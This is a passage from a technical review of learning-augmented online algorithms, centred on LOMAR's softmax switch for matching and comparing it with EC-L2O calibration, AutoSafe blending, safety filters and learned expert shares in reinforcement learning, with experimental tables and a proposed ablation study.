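A temperature of 0.01, the closest to the hard thresholds, gave the worst result, with about 45% more squared error than a temperature of 0.1. It was slightly worse than training with the hard thresholds, which gave −28.86 decibels. Cooling had the best average, and its results varied less from run to run, but it beat a constant temperature of 0.5 by only 0.12 decibels, less than the spread between runs at 0.5.

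Low temperatures fail in this method for a different reason than they would in LOMAR. Cumlin and Chatterjee pass gradients through the curve, whose steepest slope is inversely proportional to the temperature, so the gradients became large and erratic at 0.01. LOMAR's useful gradient doesn't pass through the curve, so its problem at a low temperature is missing feedback. Both are reasons not to start at a low temperature, but the wide range of constant temperatures that worked for particle filters may not work for matching. Li and colleagues report no comparison of temperatures, so it is unknown whether lowering the temperature improves LOMAR over keeping it at a sensible constant.

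A third option is to learn the temperature during training. *Early-Exit Graph Neural Networks* (2025) does this for a Gumbel-softmax choice of when a network should stop computing. A small layer computes a temperature for each node of a graph, and a constant in the formula caps it.

In LOMAR, learning the temperature from the reward could move the soft switch further from the one that will be deployed. If the policy always proposes B in the example with three options, the soft system earns $4+3q$ on average, which is 4.17 at a temperature of 1 and approaches 5.5 as the temperature rises. Training would therefore raise the temperature. A learned temperature would need a cap that falls during training, and someone would still have to choose the cap's schedule.

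## What the matching experiments measured

Li and colleagues tested LOMAR as a whole and didn't vary the temperature or any other part of the soft switch. They mainly compared policies trained with the switch to a policy trained without it, running all of them behind the same hard switch in testing. On problems similar to the training data, training with the switch raised the average reward by less than 1%. On much larger problems it raised the average reward by up to 10%, but the expert alone did even better on those problems.

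### The test problems and the baselines

The film problems come from MovieLens, a public collection of ratings with 3,952 films and 6,040 users. Each problem has 10 films and 60 users, and a film can go to only one user. Li and colleagues trained the policies on 20,000 such problems and tested them on 1,000 others. They used the greedy algorithm as the expert, because Alomrani and colleagues had found it a strong baseline, and set the slack to zero.

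They compared LOMAR with four alternatives:

- DRL is a policy trained and tested without the switch.
- DRL-OS is the same policy with the hard switch added for testing.
- Greedy is the expert alone.
- The offline optimum is the best matching in hindsight, which they computed with a commercial solver.

The learned policies all used the same small network, with three layers of 100 units. DRL-OS follows the usual practice of training a policy first and adding a safeguard afterwards, so comparing it with LOMAR measures the effect of switching-aware training.

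Li and colleagues report each algorithm's average reward and its worst-case ratio, the smallest fraction of the optimal reward that it earned on any test problem. Unlike LOMAR's guarantee, this ratio describes only the sampled problems.

### Film recommendations

The table gives average rewards, with worst-case ratios in brackets. For comparison, DRL scored 12.909 (0.544), greedy scored 11.000 (0.723), and the optimum averaged 13.209.

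| Policy | Tested at ρ = 0.4 | Tested at ρ = 0.6 | Tested at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRL-OS | 12.315 (0.800) | 11.919 (0.787) | 11.524 (0.773) |
| LOMAR trained at 0.4 | 12.364 (0.819) | 11.982 (0.807) | 11.538 (0.766) |
| LOMAR trained at 0.6 | 12.288 (0.804) | 11.990 (0.807) | 11.543 (0.762) |
| LOMAR trained at 0.8 | 12.284 (0.804) | 11.989 (0.800) | 11.561 (0.765) |

When training and testing used the same robustness level ρ, LOMAR earned 0.4% more than DRL-OS at ρ = 0.4, 0.6% more at 0.6 and 0.3% more at 0.8. These gains are small even compared with the loss caused by the switch. At ρ = 0.4, adding the switch lowered the DRL policy's average by 0.594, and switching-aware training recovered 0.049 of that, or about 8%. It recovered about 7% of the loss at ρ = 0.6 and 3% at 0.8.

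The switch improved worst-case performance far more than switching-aware training did. At ρ = 0.4, DRL-OS never earned less than 80% of the optimum, a better worst case than either DRL or greedy had alone. Switching-aware training raised this minimum to 82%. At ρ = 0.8, the training lowered the minimum slightly, from 77.3% to 76.5%, which Li and colleagues attribute to a few hard problems in the test set.

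The worst-case ratio also fell as ρ rose, even though a higher ρ means a stronger guarantee. A high ρ makes the system behave more like greedy, whose worst result was poor. At ρ = 0.8, DRL-OS earned about the same as greedy on most of the problems.

In every column, the best average came from training and testing at the same ρ. But when the test used ρ = 0.4, the policies trained at 0.6 and 0.8 did slightly worse than DRL-OS, whose policy was trained without the switch. Training a policy with a much stricter switch than the one used in testing may therefore be worse than training it without a switch, though the differences are only about 0.03.

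### How much control the switch left to the policy

The way the switching condition works on these problems may partly explain the small gains. Greedy always assigns a user a film if a suitable one is left. With six users for every film, it probably assigns all ten films well before the last user arrives.

Once greedy has done so, its reward can't rise further. The reserve is also zero, because the system can't have used any film more often than greedy has. The system's reward already meets the requirement and can't fall, so the switching margin stays at zero or above and the switch accepts every later proposal.

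The switch therefore restricts the policy only while greedy still has films to give out. By the time greedy finishes, the system must have earned at least ρ times greedy's reward. If all of greedy's matches have the same value, this takes four matches at ρ = 0.4, six at 0.6 and eight at 0.8. The policy can keep the other six, four or two films for later users and decide freely who gets them.

This is consistent with the averages falling as ρ rises. It may also explain why a policy trained alone performs so well when used with the switch. After greedy finishes, the remaining task is an ordinary problem with some films no longer available, and the policy was trained on many such problems.

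The same calculation casts doubt on how severe the gridlock would have been in this test. Even behind a hard switch, an untrained policy that sometimes proposed to skip a user would have some films left when greedy finished. The rewards from those films would depend on the policy's own choices, so it could learn from them. This effect would be strongest at ρ = 0.4 and weakest at 0.8.

### Assigning tasks to workers

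The crowdsourcing problems come from the gMission dataset. The weight of a match is the task's reward times the worker's chance of success, which depends on the worker's location and the type of task. Li and colleagues trained new policies on problems with 10 workers and 60 tasks, again with greedy as the expert.

On test problems of the same size, DRL averaged 5.819 with a worst-case ratio of 0.604, while greedy averaged 4.508 with a worst-case ratio of 0.432. The learned policy was better on both measures, so following greedy more closely tended to make the system worse.

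| ρ in testing | DRL-OS | LOMAR, same ρ in training | Highest average from any LOMAR policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.553 (0.599) | 5.573 (0.598) | 5.573, trained at 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 5.389 (0.591) | 5.420 (0.619) | 5.429, trained at 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 5.102 (0.543) | 5.110 (0.521) | 5.115, trained at 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 4.836 (0.495) | 4.839 (0.540) | 4.839, trained at 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9 |

The gains in average reward are again under 1%, and at ρ = 0.9 the gain is 0.003. Matching ρ between training and testing was not always best, since the policy trained at 0.4 also had the highest average reward in the tests at 0.6 and 0.8. Li and colleagues suggest that this happened partly by chance in the test set and partly because DRL was already the best algorithm here, which favors training with a weaker switch. As with the films, policies trained at 0.8 and 0.9 did slightly worse than DRL-OS in the test at ρ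 = 0.4.

### Larger problems than the policy trained on

The largest differences appeared when Li and colleagues tested the gMission policies on problems with 100 workers and 100 tasks. The network can handle a different number of workers because it scores each worker-task pair separately with the same parameters, but the policies were no longer well suited to the problems. DRL averaged 32.938 with a worst-case ratio of 0.576, while greedy averaged 40.830 with a ratio of 0.824.

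The change in the ratio of tasks to workers is a likely reason. During training there were six tasks for every worker, so it was worth keeping a worker free for a better task. With as many workers as tasks, a policy that still holds workers back will leave some of them unused.

| Policy | Tested at ρ = 0.4 | Tested at ρ = 0.6 | Tested at ρ = 0.8 | Tested at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRL-OS | 33.580 (0.604) | 34.973 (0.680) | 37.939 (0.758) | 39.772 (0.794) |
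| LOMAR trained at 0.4 | 37.030 (0.707) | 37.490 (0.731) | 38.866 (0.775) | 40.057 (0.803) |
| LOMAR trained at 0.6 | 38.199 (0.750) | 38.518 (0.762) | 39.502 (0.782) | 40.377 (0.806) |
| LOMAR trained at 0.8 | 38.324 (0.750) | 38.505 (0.756) | 39.385 (0.794) | 40.239 (0.812) |
| LOMAR trained at 0.9 | 38.538 (0.766) | 38.727 (0.767) | 39.552 (0.781) | 40.332 (0.798) |

With matching robustness levels, LOMAR earned about 10% more than DRL-OS at ρ = 0.4 and 0.6, 4% more at 0.8 and 1% more at 0.9. Every LOMAR policy beat DRL-OS on both measures in every test.

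Yet none of them reached greedy's average. The best result in the table, 40.377, is 1.1% below it, so an operator who knew that the problems had changed would have done best to turn the learned policy off. The switch can't do this on its own, because it only checks whether the system is keeping up with a set fraction of the expert's reward. DRL alone already earned 81% of greedy's average, so a requirement of 40% hardly restrains it, and adding the switch at ρ = 0.4 raised DRL's average by only 0.642.

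At ρ = 0.4, LOMAR earned 3.450 more than DRL-OS, over five times what the switch had added to DRL. This suggests that LOMAR's gain came more from its policy making better proposals on these unfamiliar problems than from coping better with overrides. The policy trained at ρ = 0.9 did best in the tests at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, perhaps because a stricter switch in training made it depend less on the old proportions of workers and tasks. Running LOMAR's policies without the switch would test this explanation, but Li and colleagues don't report such results, and they caution that these policies may not perform well alone.

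### A different expert and free disposal

Li and colleagues also tried online secretary matching (OSM), an expert with a stronger theoretical guarantee. OSM achieves a ratio of $1/e$, the best possible for random arrival order. It turns away roughly the first 37% of arrivals, or 22 of the 60 users. On the ordinary film problems, where the order is not strictly random, OSM's worst-case ratio was lower than greedy's.

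To meet OSM's assumption, they shuffled the order of the users in one typical problem. They averaged the results over 100 random orders and repeated this 100 times.

| Algorithm | Average share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| DRL | 97.9% |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.2 | 96.9% |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.4 | 94.3% |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.6 | 91.0% |
| LOMAR, ρ = 0.8 | 88.0% |
| OSM | 84.6% |

LOMAR kept about 92% of DRL's advantage over OSM at ρ = 0.2 and about a quarter of it at ρ = 0.8. The standard deviation of the averages across repeats was less than one percentage point, but the repeats differed only in how a single problem was shuffled.

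OSM restricts the policy in almost the opposite way from greedy. While OSM is turning users away, its reward is zero, so the switch lets the policy skip any number of users. But each match the system makes in this period adds 5, the largest possible weight, to the reserve, so the matches so far must be worth at least 5ρ on average. That is 1 at ρ = 0.2 and 4 at ρ = 0.8. In the film problems, even the optimum averages only about 1.3 per film, so a high ρ rules out nearly all early matches.

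The free-disposal test used 5 films and 60 users, and only the most valuable match for each film counted towards the total. Greedy was again the expert. LOMAR's average fell from 7.764 at ρ = 0.2 to 7.256 at ρ = 0.8. The averages for DRL, greedy and the optimum were 8.172, 6.932 and 8.359. LOMAR's worst-case ratio was 0.738 at ρ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.729 at ρ = 0.8, again better than either of its parts alone, with DRL at 0.623 and greedy at 0.678.

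The shuffled-order and free-disposal figures don't include DRL-OS, so they can't show whether training with the switch helped. They do show that the switch works with another expert and another version of the problem.

### How firm the evidence is

LOMAR has a higher average than DRL-OS in all eleven comparisons with the same ρ in training and testing, across the two gMission tests and the film test. But these comparisons are not independent, because every DRL-OS result on a dataset comes from the same DRL policy. If that policy came from a slightly unlucky training run, all the comparisons on that dataset would favor LOMAR.

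Li and colleagues reproduced the earlier results of Alomrani and colleagues with the same setup, so a badly trained baseline is unlikely. This doesn't rule out a difference of half a percent, since they report one result for each setting and no spread over repeated training runs.

The choice of test problems adds more uncertainty. If the difference in reward between LOMAR and DRL-OS varied by about 1 from one film problem to the next, its average over 1,000 problems would have a standard error of about 0.03. The gains of 0.037 to 0.071 would then be between one and just over two standard errors. Li and colleagues don't report how much the difference varied. The gains of more than 3 points on the larger gMission problems are much less likely to be due to chance.

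Even a reliable gain would not show that the softmax switch caused it, because Li and colleagues did not test a hard switch in training or different temperatures. DRL-OS and LOMAR differ in whether training included the expert, so any method that mixed the expert's actions into training might have produced the same improvement.

Independent researchers do not seem to have rerun the experiments, and later work has mostly taken up LOMAR's switching rule and guarantee. Choo and colleagues give a theoretical comparison of LOMAR's guarantee and their own. *MAGNOLIA* (2024) trains a neural network to predict how much reward is still to come in a matching problem. It notes that using these predictions in LOMAR's switching framework would give an algorithm that is competitive against any fixed online algorithm. This algorithm would use the hard switch with a separately trained model, as DRL-OS does.

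Yang and colleagues also use MovieLens in their work on budgeted matching, with 10 films and 100 users per problem. Their matching problem differs from LOMAR's, so the rewards are not comparable.

### An experiment to isolate the softmax switch

A better experiment would compare several ways of training and test every policy behind the same hard switch. Six versions would be enough to distinguish between the main explanations.

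| Training method | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| No switch (DRL-OS) | The result of ignoring the switch |
| Hard switch throughout | Whether the gridlock occurs, and how much it costs |
| No switch for the first half, then the hard switch | Whether pretraining is enough |
| Coin flip between policy and expert, with fixed odds of one half | Whether any mixing with the expert gives the same benefit |
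| Soft switch at a constant temperature | Whether basing the odds on the switching margin helps |
| Soft switch with a falling temperature | Whether cooling adds anything |

All six methods should use the same network, training problems and number of updates. The experimenters would choose the temperatures on validation problems, then run each method about ten times with different random starting parameters. They should record the average and worst-case results, and how often the hard switch would have accepted the policy's proposals over the course of training. In a gridlock, that share would stay close to zero.

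If the hard switch did as well as the soft one, the softmax would be unnecessary on those problems. If the fixed coin flip did as well as the soft switch, LOMAR's benefit would come from mixing in the expert's actions, and the formula for the follow probability would matter little.

The film problems may also be too easy a test, because greedy soon runs out of films and the switch then stops intervening. Training and testing on problems with equal numbers of workers and tasks, where each worker takes one task, would be a harder test. Greedy would still have free workers until near the end, so the switch could reject proposals for almost the whole run.

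The experiment would take a modest amount of computing time. The first and fourth methods don't depend on ρ, so ten runs of each are enough. The other four need ten runs at each of three robustness levels, which makes 140 runs in total. Li and colleagues usually needed at most eight hours per run on an NVIDIA K80 graphics processor. At eight hours each, the runs would take 1,120 hours on a single K80, plus the time to choose the temperatures.

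## Training through a blended or corrected action

LOMAR's soft switch carries out either the policy's choice or the expert's, because an arrival can't be split between two items. Many other systems choose numbers, such as a steering angle or an amount of power, and can carry out an action between the policy's and the expert's. A small change in the policy's proposal then causes a small change in the action. If the correction applied to the proposal is differentiable, backpropagation can pass through it to compute how the policy should adjust its proposals.

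### Expert-calibrated learning

Li, Yang and Ren, who designed LOMAR, had used this approach a year earlier in *Expert-Calibrated Learning for Online Optimization with Switching Costs* (2022). The paper studies systems that incur two costs at every step. One depends on how well the action suits current conditions, and the other grows with the square of the change from the previous action. The test case is a data center that cuts its power use when wind and solar power fall short, where cutting by the wrong amount and changing the cut abruptly both add to the total cost.

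Their method, EC-L2O, goes through three stages at each step.

1. It finds $v$, the action that would be best if changes cost nothing.
2. The network proposes an action $\tilde x$.
3. An expert algorithm, the calibrator, carries out the action $x$ that minimizes

$$f(x) + k_1\,c(x, x_{\text{prev}}) + k_2\,c(x, v) + k_3\,c(x, \tilde x).$$

Here $f$ is the cost of the action under current conditions, and $c$ is a squared distance. The ratio $k_3/k_1$ sets how closely the calibrator follows the network. If $k_3$ is zero, the network has no effect and the calibrator becomes an existing expert algorithm, which has the best worst-case ratio any online algorithm can achieve.

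Suppose the shortage is 10 units, the previous cut was 2, and each cost is half the squared difference. With $k_1 = k_3 = 1$ and $k_2 = 0$, the calibrated action is the average of the shortage, the previous cut and the proposal. If the network proposes 9, the data center cuts 7. The cost is 4.5 for the mismatch and 12.5 for the change, or 17 in total, compared with 25 for cutting the proposed 9. Each extra unit in the proposal adds a third of a unit to the cut, so backpropagation uses a derivative of 1/3.

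The example also shows why it matters whether training measures the cost before or after calibration. Suppose shortages will stay high, so the best cut now is 8. A network trained without the calibrator learns to propose 8, which the calibrator then reduces to 6.67. A network trained through the calibrator learns to propose 12, which the calibrator reduces to 8, so the data center makes the best cut.

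But 12 is a poor action on its own, since it exceeds the whole shortage, and the calibrator's guarantee weakens as proposals move away from the optimum. EC-L2O therefore trains on a weighted sum of the cost after calibration and a penalty for proposals that are too far from the best actions in hindsight.

In general, the calibrator has to solve a minimization problem and has no simple formula to differentiate. Li and colleagues get the exact derivative by differentiating the condition that the slope is zero at the minimum. They rejected estimating the derivative by trial and error because that takes many samples, especially since each action affects all the later ones. They also rejected training a second network to imitate the calibrator, because that takes many samples too and the network's gradients may be wrong.

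The guarantee depends on the prediction error $E$, which is the total squared distance between the proposals and the best actions in hindsight, divided by the optimal cost. For the data center's settings, with a trust ratio of 0.5 and the best choice of $k_2$, the cost is at most $(2.36 + 2.5E)$ times the optimum. The limit for the expert alone is 3.70 times the optimum, so adding the network improves the guarantee when $E$ is below about 0.54. The worst case for the network alone is at least $(1 + 10.5E)$ times the optimum, so calibration is certain to improve the worst case when $E$ exceeds about 0.17.

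However, the calibrated limit keeps growing with $E$, whereas LOMAR's guarantee holds for any network. Li and colleagues cite a proof that this growth is unavoidable in their problem, because an algorithm that beats the expert's ratio when predictions are perfect can't also have a bounded ratio when they are arbitrarily bad.

Li and colleagues trained on weather data from the first two months of 2015 and tested on the last nine. EC-L2O had a lower average cost than the expert alone, the network alone, and a network trained alone but deployed with the same calibrator. The last comparison corresponds to LOMAR against DRL-OS. EC-L2O's worst-case ratio was not much higher than the expert's. The change of season probably helped it beat the network alone, because the calibrator doesn't depend on training data. The two calibrated systems used different trust ratios, 0.5 for EC-L2O and 0.3 for the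 other, but EC-L2O also had the best trade-offs between average and worst-case cost when they varied the settings.

### From numbers to a choice of one item

This approach doesn't directly apply to matching. A calibrator could adjust the scores of items A and B smoothly, but the system must still pick one of them, and the gradient can't pass through that choice. LOMAR therefore trains with REINFORCE.

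LOBM, the group's 2024 algorithm for budgeted matching, combines the two approaches. Its network gives each item a discount, and the item's score is its reward multiplied by one minus that discount. LOBM moves each discount to the nearest value in a range that preserves the guarantee, then picks the item with the highest score. The guarantee therefore also holds during training, and the deployed system needs no separate hard switch. Yang and colleagues point out that the correction has a derivative but the final choice doesn't, so they too train with a policy gradient.

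On film problems, some of them deliberately altered, the network alone averaged 93.55% of the optimum, with a worst case of 79.0%. LOBM averaged 93.72%, with a worst case of 85.4%. An algorithm without learning came close, averaging 93.44% with a worst case of 85.2%. These figures compare complete systems, so they don't measure how much training through the correction contributed.

### AutoSafe

A more recent method applies blending to machines. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, call it AutoSafe. Lui Sha, who introduced the Simplex architecture, is one of its designers. The system carries out

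$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{expert}},$$

where the expert is a certified fallback controller and λ is its weight in the blend. If the policy proposes a force of 10, the expert would apply 2, and λ is 0.25, the machine applies 8.

The weight depends on a safety margin Δ, which is 1 when the machine is clearly safe and 0 at the boundary of the region that the expert can keep safe:

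$$\lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-\Delta)}-1}{e^{p}-1}.$$

The sharpness $p$ determines how late the expert intervenes. The policy network outputs $p$, which was between 1 and 25 in the experiments and can vary with the machine's state.

| Safety margin Δ | Expert's weight at $p=1$ | $p=5$ | $p=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | under 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
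| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A critic predicts the return from the action carried out. Its gradient with respect to that action is multiplied by $1-\lambda$ on the way back to the policy, so the policy gets three quarters of it when $\lambda$ is 0.25. The sharpness $p$ also gets a gradient, because changing it shifts the action towards the policy or the expert. In LOMAR, by contrast, the gradient of the follow probability contributes nothing useful. AutoSafe can also learn $p$ from reward without the problem that a learned temperature causes in LOMAR, because it uses the same blend in training and deployment.

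AutoSafe keeps a hard trigger. If the monitor detects that the machine is at the boundary or about to break a safety limit, λ becomes 1 and the expert takes over completely. The policy's gradient is then zero, as with any hard switch. Blending makes these takeovers less frequent by slowing the approach to the boundary. It also shrinks the policy's exploration noise along with the rest of the proposed action.

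Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a Simplex-style hard switch that used the same expert and learning algorithm. The table shows returns (higher is better) and violation counts, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Hard switch: return | Violations | AutoSafe: return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Controlling blood glucose | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
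| Flying a quadrotor to a target | 17.5 | 50.0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| Walking a four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

The quadrotor result is the most convincing, because AutoSafe stayed far ahead at every safety threshold that left the policy any control. On the walking robot, AutoSafe's advantage is well within the variation between runs, and it reversed at a stricter threshold, where the hard switch earned 1,969 and AutoSafe 1,479. The zero violations in the last two rows also depend on the threshold. AutoSafe averaged one violation on each of those two tasks at the loosest setting, which the first two tasks used.

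A further test on the cart suggests why the hard switch did badly. The expert always steered the cart to the center, but the task rewarded a position up to 0.2 metres away. With the hard switch and an off-center target, overrides stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's errors rose sharply. With AutoSafe, the expert's weight kept falling. The learned sharpness was higher for targets farther from the center, which left more control to the policy.

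These results don't isolate the effect of the gradient through the blend, because AutoSafe also intervenes earlier and more gently than the hard switch. They do show that blending needs the hard trigger or something like it. An earlier method, AdaLam, tunes the blending weight only for task performance and doesn't explicitly enforce safety. It averaged about 47,000 violations on the quadrotor task.

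Cao and colleagues also tried raising the sharpness on a fixed linear or exponential schedule, which worked about as well as learning it, except on the quadrotor. They then used AutoSafe to train a policy on a real cart and pole. A small onboard computer selected actions 50 times a second while a separate workstation updated the policy.

### Training with a safety filter in the loop

A safety filter that moves an unsafe action to the closest safe one is another kind of continuous correction. Suppose a robot 2 metres from a wall may approach it at no more than 1 metre per second. If the policy proposes 3 metres per second towards the wall and 1 sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 1 and leaves the sideways speed alone. The result would be the same if the policy proposed 2 or 5 metres per second towards the wall, so backpropagation through the filter gives no gradient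 in that direction. It still gives a gradient for the sideways speed.

This loss explains why several runs that backpropagated through the filter failed to converge in the earlier comparison by Markgraf and colleagues. They prove that the best achievable return is the same whether training differentiates the filter or treats it as part of the environment, so the difficulty is in reaching that return. One remedy adds the distance between the proposal and the corrected action to the training loss, which pulls the proposal of 3 back towards 1. They also suggest training a second critic to predict future penalties for corrections. With suitable remedies, backpropagating through the filter matched or outperformed treating it as part of the environment on a range of tasks.

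*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) compares training with a filter, with a penalty for needing it, with both and with neither. The simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The filter has a simple formula, but the learning algorithm treats it as part of the environment and doesn't differentiate through it. The table gives success rates in 1,000 random test environments.

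| Training | Filter on in testing | Filter off in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The filter alone gave the policy little incentive to avoid proposing unsafe actions, and the penalty added one. Without the figure in the top left cell, which is the counterpart of DRL-OS, the 98.8% isn't enough to tell whether training with the filter improved the combined system. The same team trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both the filter and the penalty. The robot then climbed real stairs 0.3 metres high with no filter running, while a robot trained without the filter or the penalty stumbled.

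In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a policy controlling a drifting car learned faster and achieved a higher average reward when trained with a filter than without one. Early in training, the filter heavily changed the policy's steering plans, but the car still strayed so far from its path that runs ended early. The filter corrected the policy less often as training went on. The policy evidently still got a useful learning signal despite the filter's frequent corrections.

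Some systems combine correction with replacement. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* searches for the nearest action that a learned critic rates as safe, using a fixed number of small steps. If it finds none, a fallback policy takes over.

### Comparison with the softmax switch

| Method | Type of action | Source of the gradient | Guarantee during training | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
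| LOMAR's softmax switch | One item from a list | Probability of the choice, weighted by the return | None; the hard switch restores it in deployment | Many runs to average out noise |
| EC-L2O | Numbers | Known cost, differentiated through the calibrator | A limit that loosens as proposals get worse | A minimization at every step |
| AutoSafe | Numbers | Critic's slope, passed through the blend | The expert's certificate, through the hard trigger | One expert action and a short formula |
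| Differentiable safety filter | Numbers | Critic's slope, passed through the correction | As good as the filter's model of safety | Usually a minimization at every step |

Differentiating a known cost gives a direction for improvement from a single run, whereas REINFORCE has to compare the returns of many runs. But REINFORCE doesn't need the cost formula that EC-L2O requires or the accurate critic that AutoSafe requires.

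AutoSafe adds a modest amount of computation. On the cart task, Cao and colleagues measured about 3.7 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.4 for the hard switch and 8.2 for a filter that solves a minimization problem each time.

### When the average of two safe actions is unsafe

Blending assumes that the actions between the policy's proposal and the expert's action are also reasonable, which can be false even when both are safe. Suppose a small robot is driving towards a round post with a radius of 1 metre, whose centre is 4 metres ahead. The policy proposes to turn 30 degrees left, and the expert would turn 30 degrees right. Either course passes 2 metres from the centre and clears the post by 1 metre, but averaging them sends the robot straight ahead into the post.

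The robot hits the post if it holds any heading within about 14.5 degrees of straight ahead, and every blend that gives the expert a weight between 0.26 and 0.74 produces such a heading. A weight that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 passes through that range. AutoSafe's hard trigger prevents the collision only if it acts while the expert can still avoid the post.

The reasoning behind AutoSafe's formula assumes that the safety margin changes roughly linearly between the two actions. In this example, that assumption would predict a clearance of 1 metre for every blend, but the equal blend would drive straight into the middle of the post. Cao and colleagues note that a blend always stays within the machine's permitted range of commands, but that range includes driving straight ahead, so staying within it doesn't prevent the collision.

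Moving to the closest safe action has a related problem. A proposal 1 degree to the left becomes 14.5 degrees left, and one 1 degree to the right becomes 14.5 degrees right, so a tiny change in the proposal can change the robot's direction by 29 degrees. Markgraf and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the safe actions form a convex set, meaning that every action between two safe actions is also safe. AutoSafe's obstacle test represents the obstacle with flat boundaries that shift as the quadrotor moves. At any moment, the permitted positions form a convex region to one side of the obstacle.

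The softmax switch never executes an average of the two actions, so a single coin flip between left and right would be safe. But if it flipped again at every control step, the robot could alternate between left and right and drive almost straight ahead. The system therefore has to choose a side and keep to it until the robot has passed the post. Choosing a side, like choosing an item in matching, needs a method such as REINFORCE, but a smooth correction can still help with the steering on that side.

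## Random and learned choices between learner and expert

A random choice between the learned policy and the expert works for steering angles as well as for matching. The switching margin is only one way to set the probabilities. Robotics and control researchers have set them with a trained network, a single number learned from reward, a critic's estimates or a schedule. Most of their methods use the expert to speed up training and then remove it. LOMAR keeps its expert, so its soft switch cannot end by removing the expert.

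### A learned switch for robot navigation

In *Learning with Stochastic Guidance for Navigation*, Xie, Miao and colleagues (2018) trained a robot to reach a target without hitting obstacles. One hand-built controller headed for the target and ignored obstacles, and another only turned the robot away from obstacles. Once a second, a switch network computed probabilities for these two controllers and a learned policy, and the program drew one of the three at random using those probabilities. REINFORCE trained the switch network, while a critic-based algorithm trained the policy on the actions the robot carried out.

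Each of the two hand-built controllers earned a negative total reward alone, but a system that combined them with a learned policy earned far more than a policy trained without them. Choosing among the three at random with equal probability also helped considerably, though less than using the trained switch. Once the two controllers together made less than 15% of the decisions, Xie and colleagues phased them out over 10,000 steps, which affected performance only slightly.

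A later method, *Learning When to Trust the Expert for Guided Exploration in RL*, also trains a high-level policy to choose between the expert and the learned policy. It increasingly penalizes use of the expert during training so that the learned policy can eventually run alone. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, points out that such a high-level policy can avoid the expert where its guidance is poor.

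### Adaptive expert guidance

In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) control the switch with one number, the expert share λ. They divide each run into blocks of $k$ steps and randomly assign each whole block at its start, to the expert with probability λ and to the learned policy otherwise. The assignment doesn't depend on the state, so the probability of following the learned policy is 1 − λ in every state.

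The policy gradient uses only the blocks that the policy controlled, which is the method of recording coin flips described earlier for LOMAR. On the expert's blocks, the program trains the policy to imitate the expert's actions. The share λ has a gradient of its own:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\lambda}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \Gamma^j\,\frac{z_j-\lambda}{\lambda(1-\lambda)}\,\hat A_j\Big].$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if the expert controls block $j$ and 0 if the policy does, and $\Gamma$ discounts later blocks. The advantage $\hat A_j$ measures how much better the block turned out than the critic predicted at its start.

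The fraction is the derivative of the log-probability of the coin flip, which equals $1/\lambda$ for an expert block and $-1/(1-\lambda)$ for a policy block. Since expert blocks occur with probability $\lambda$ and policy blocks with probability $1-\lambda$, these factors cancel on average. Each block's expected contribution, before discounting, is the average advantage of expert blocks minus that of policy blocks. The expert's share therefore rises while expert blocks have the higher average advantage and falls once policy blocks do.

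The comparison is fair because the coin flip does not depend on the state, so both kinds of block start from the same mix of situations. LOMAR's soft switch favors the policy when the margin is high, so the same comparison could not separate the quality of the policy from the situations in which it acts.

Once the policy matches the expert, the difference is zero, so this gradient vanishes and λ can stop well above zero. Affinita and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for using the expert, equal to 0.3 times the standard deviation of the block advantages. Suppose each run is a single block and the standard deviation is 4, so the penalty is 1.2. If the expert is ahead by 2, the gradient is 0.8 and λ rises, but if it is ahead by only 1, the gradient is −0.2 and λ falls. When λ reaches zero, training continues as ordinary reinforcement learning.

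The blocks are necessary because the result of a single action depends mostly on the actions that follow it. With one-step blocks, the measured difference between expert and policy, relative to the noise, was close to zero or negative. Blocks of roughly 75 to 300 steps gave the clearest signal for a fixed amount of experience, and Affinita and colleagues used 100-step blocks for most tasks.

Blocks would also help with a weakness of high temperatures in LOMAR. If the five arrivals in the earlier example were consecutive, a single random choice with the same odds could cover them all. At a temperature of 10, this would raise the policy's chance of controlling all five from 4% to 53%.

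The tests covered 25 motion-control tasks and 9 grid-world tasks, each with five training runs of 20 million steps. The share started at 0.5 and could not exceed 0.7. The table gives the median number of steps needed to reach 75% of the best return on a task, and the final return as a percentage of the best method's.

| Method | Steps needed (millions) | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| Learned expert share | 5.1 | 95.8% |
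| Expert starts each run, for a shrinking period (JSRL) | 5.8 | 88.9% |
| Imitation first, then ordinary training | 6.0 | 83.4% |
| Share falls to zero over 1 million steps | 7.0 | 82.3% |
| Share falls to zero over 2.5 million steps | 6.6 | 84.9% |
| Share falls to zero over 5 million steps | 8.7 | 86.0% |
| No expert (PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm) | 11.9 | 66.5% |

The three fixed schedules did especially badly on simulated humanoid tasks. On the standing task, they ended with returns of about 35, compared with 993 for the learned share. But even the longest schedule removed the expert after a quarter of training, so a slower one might have done better.

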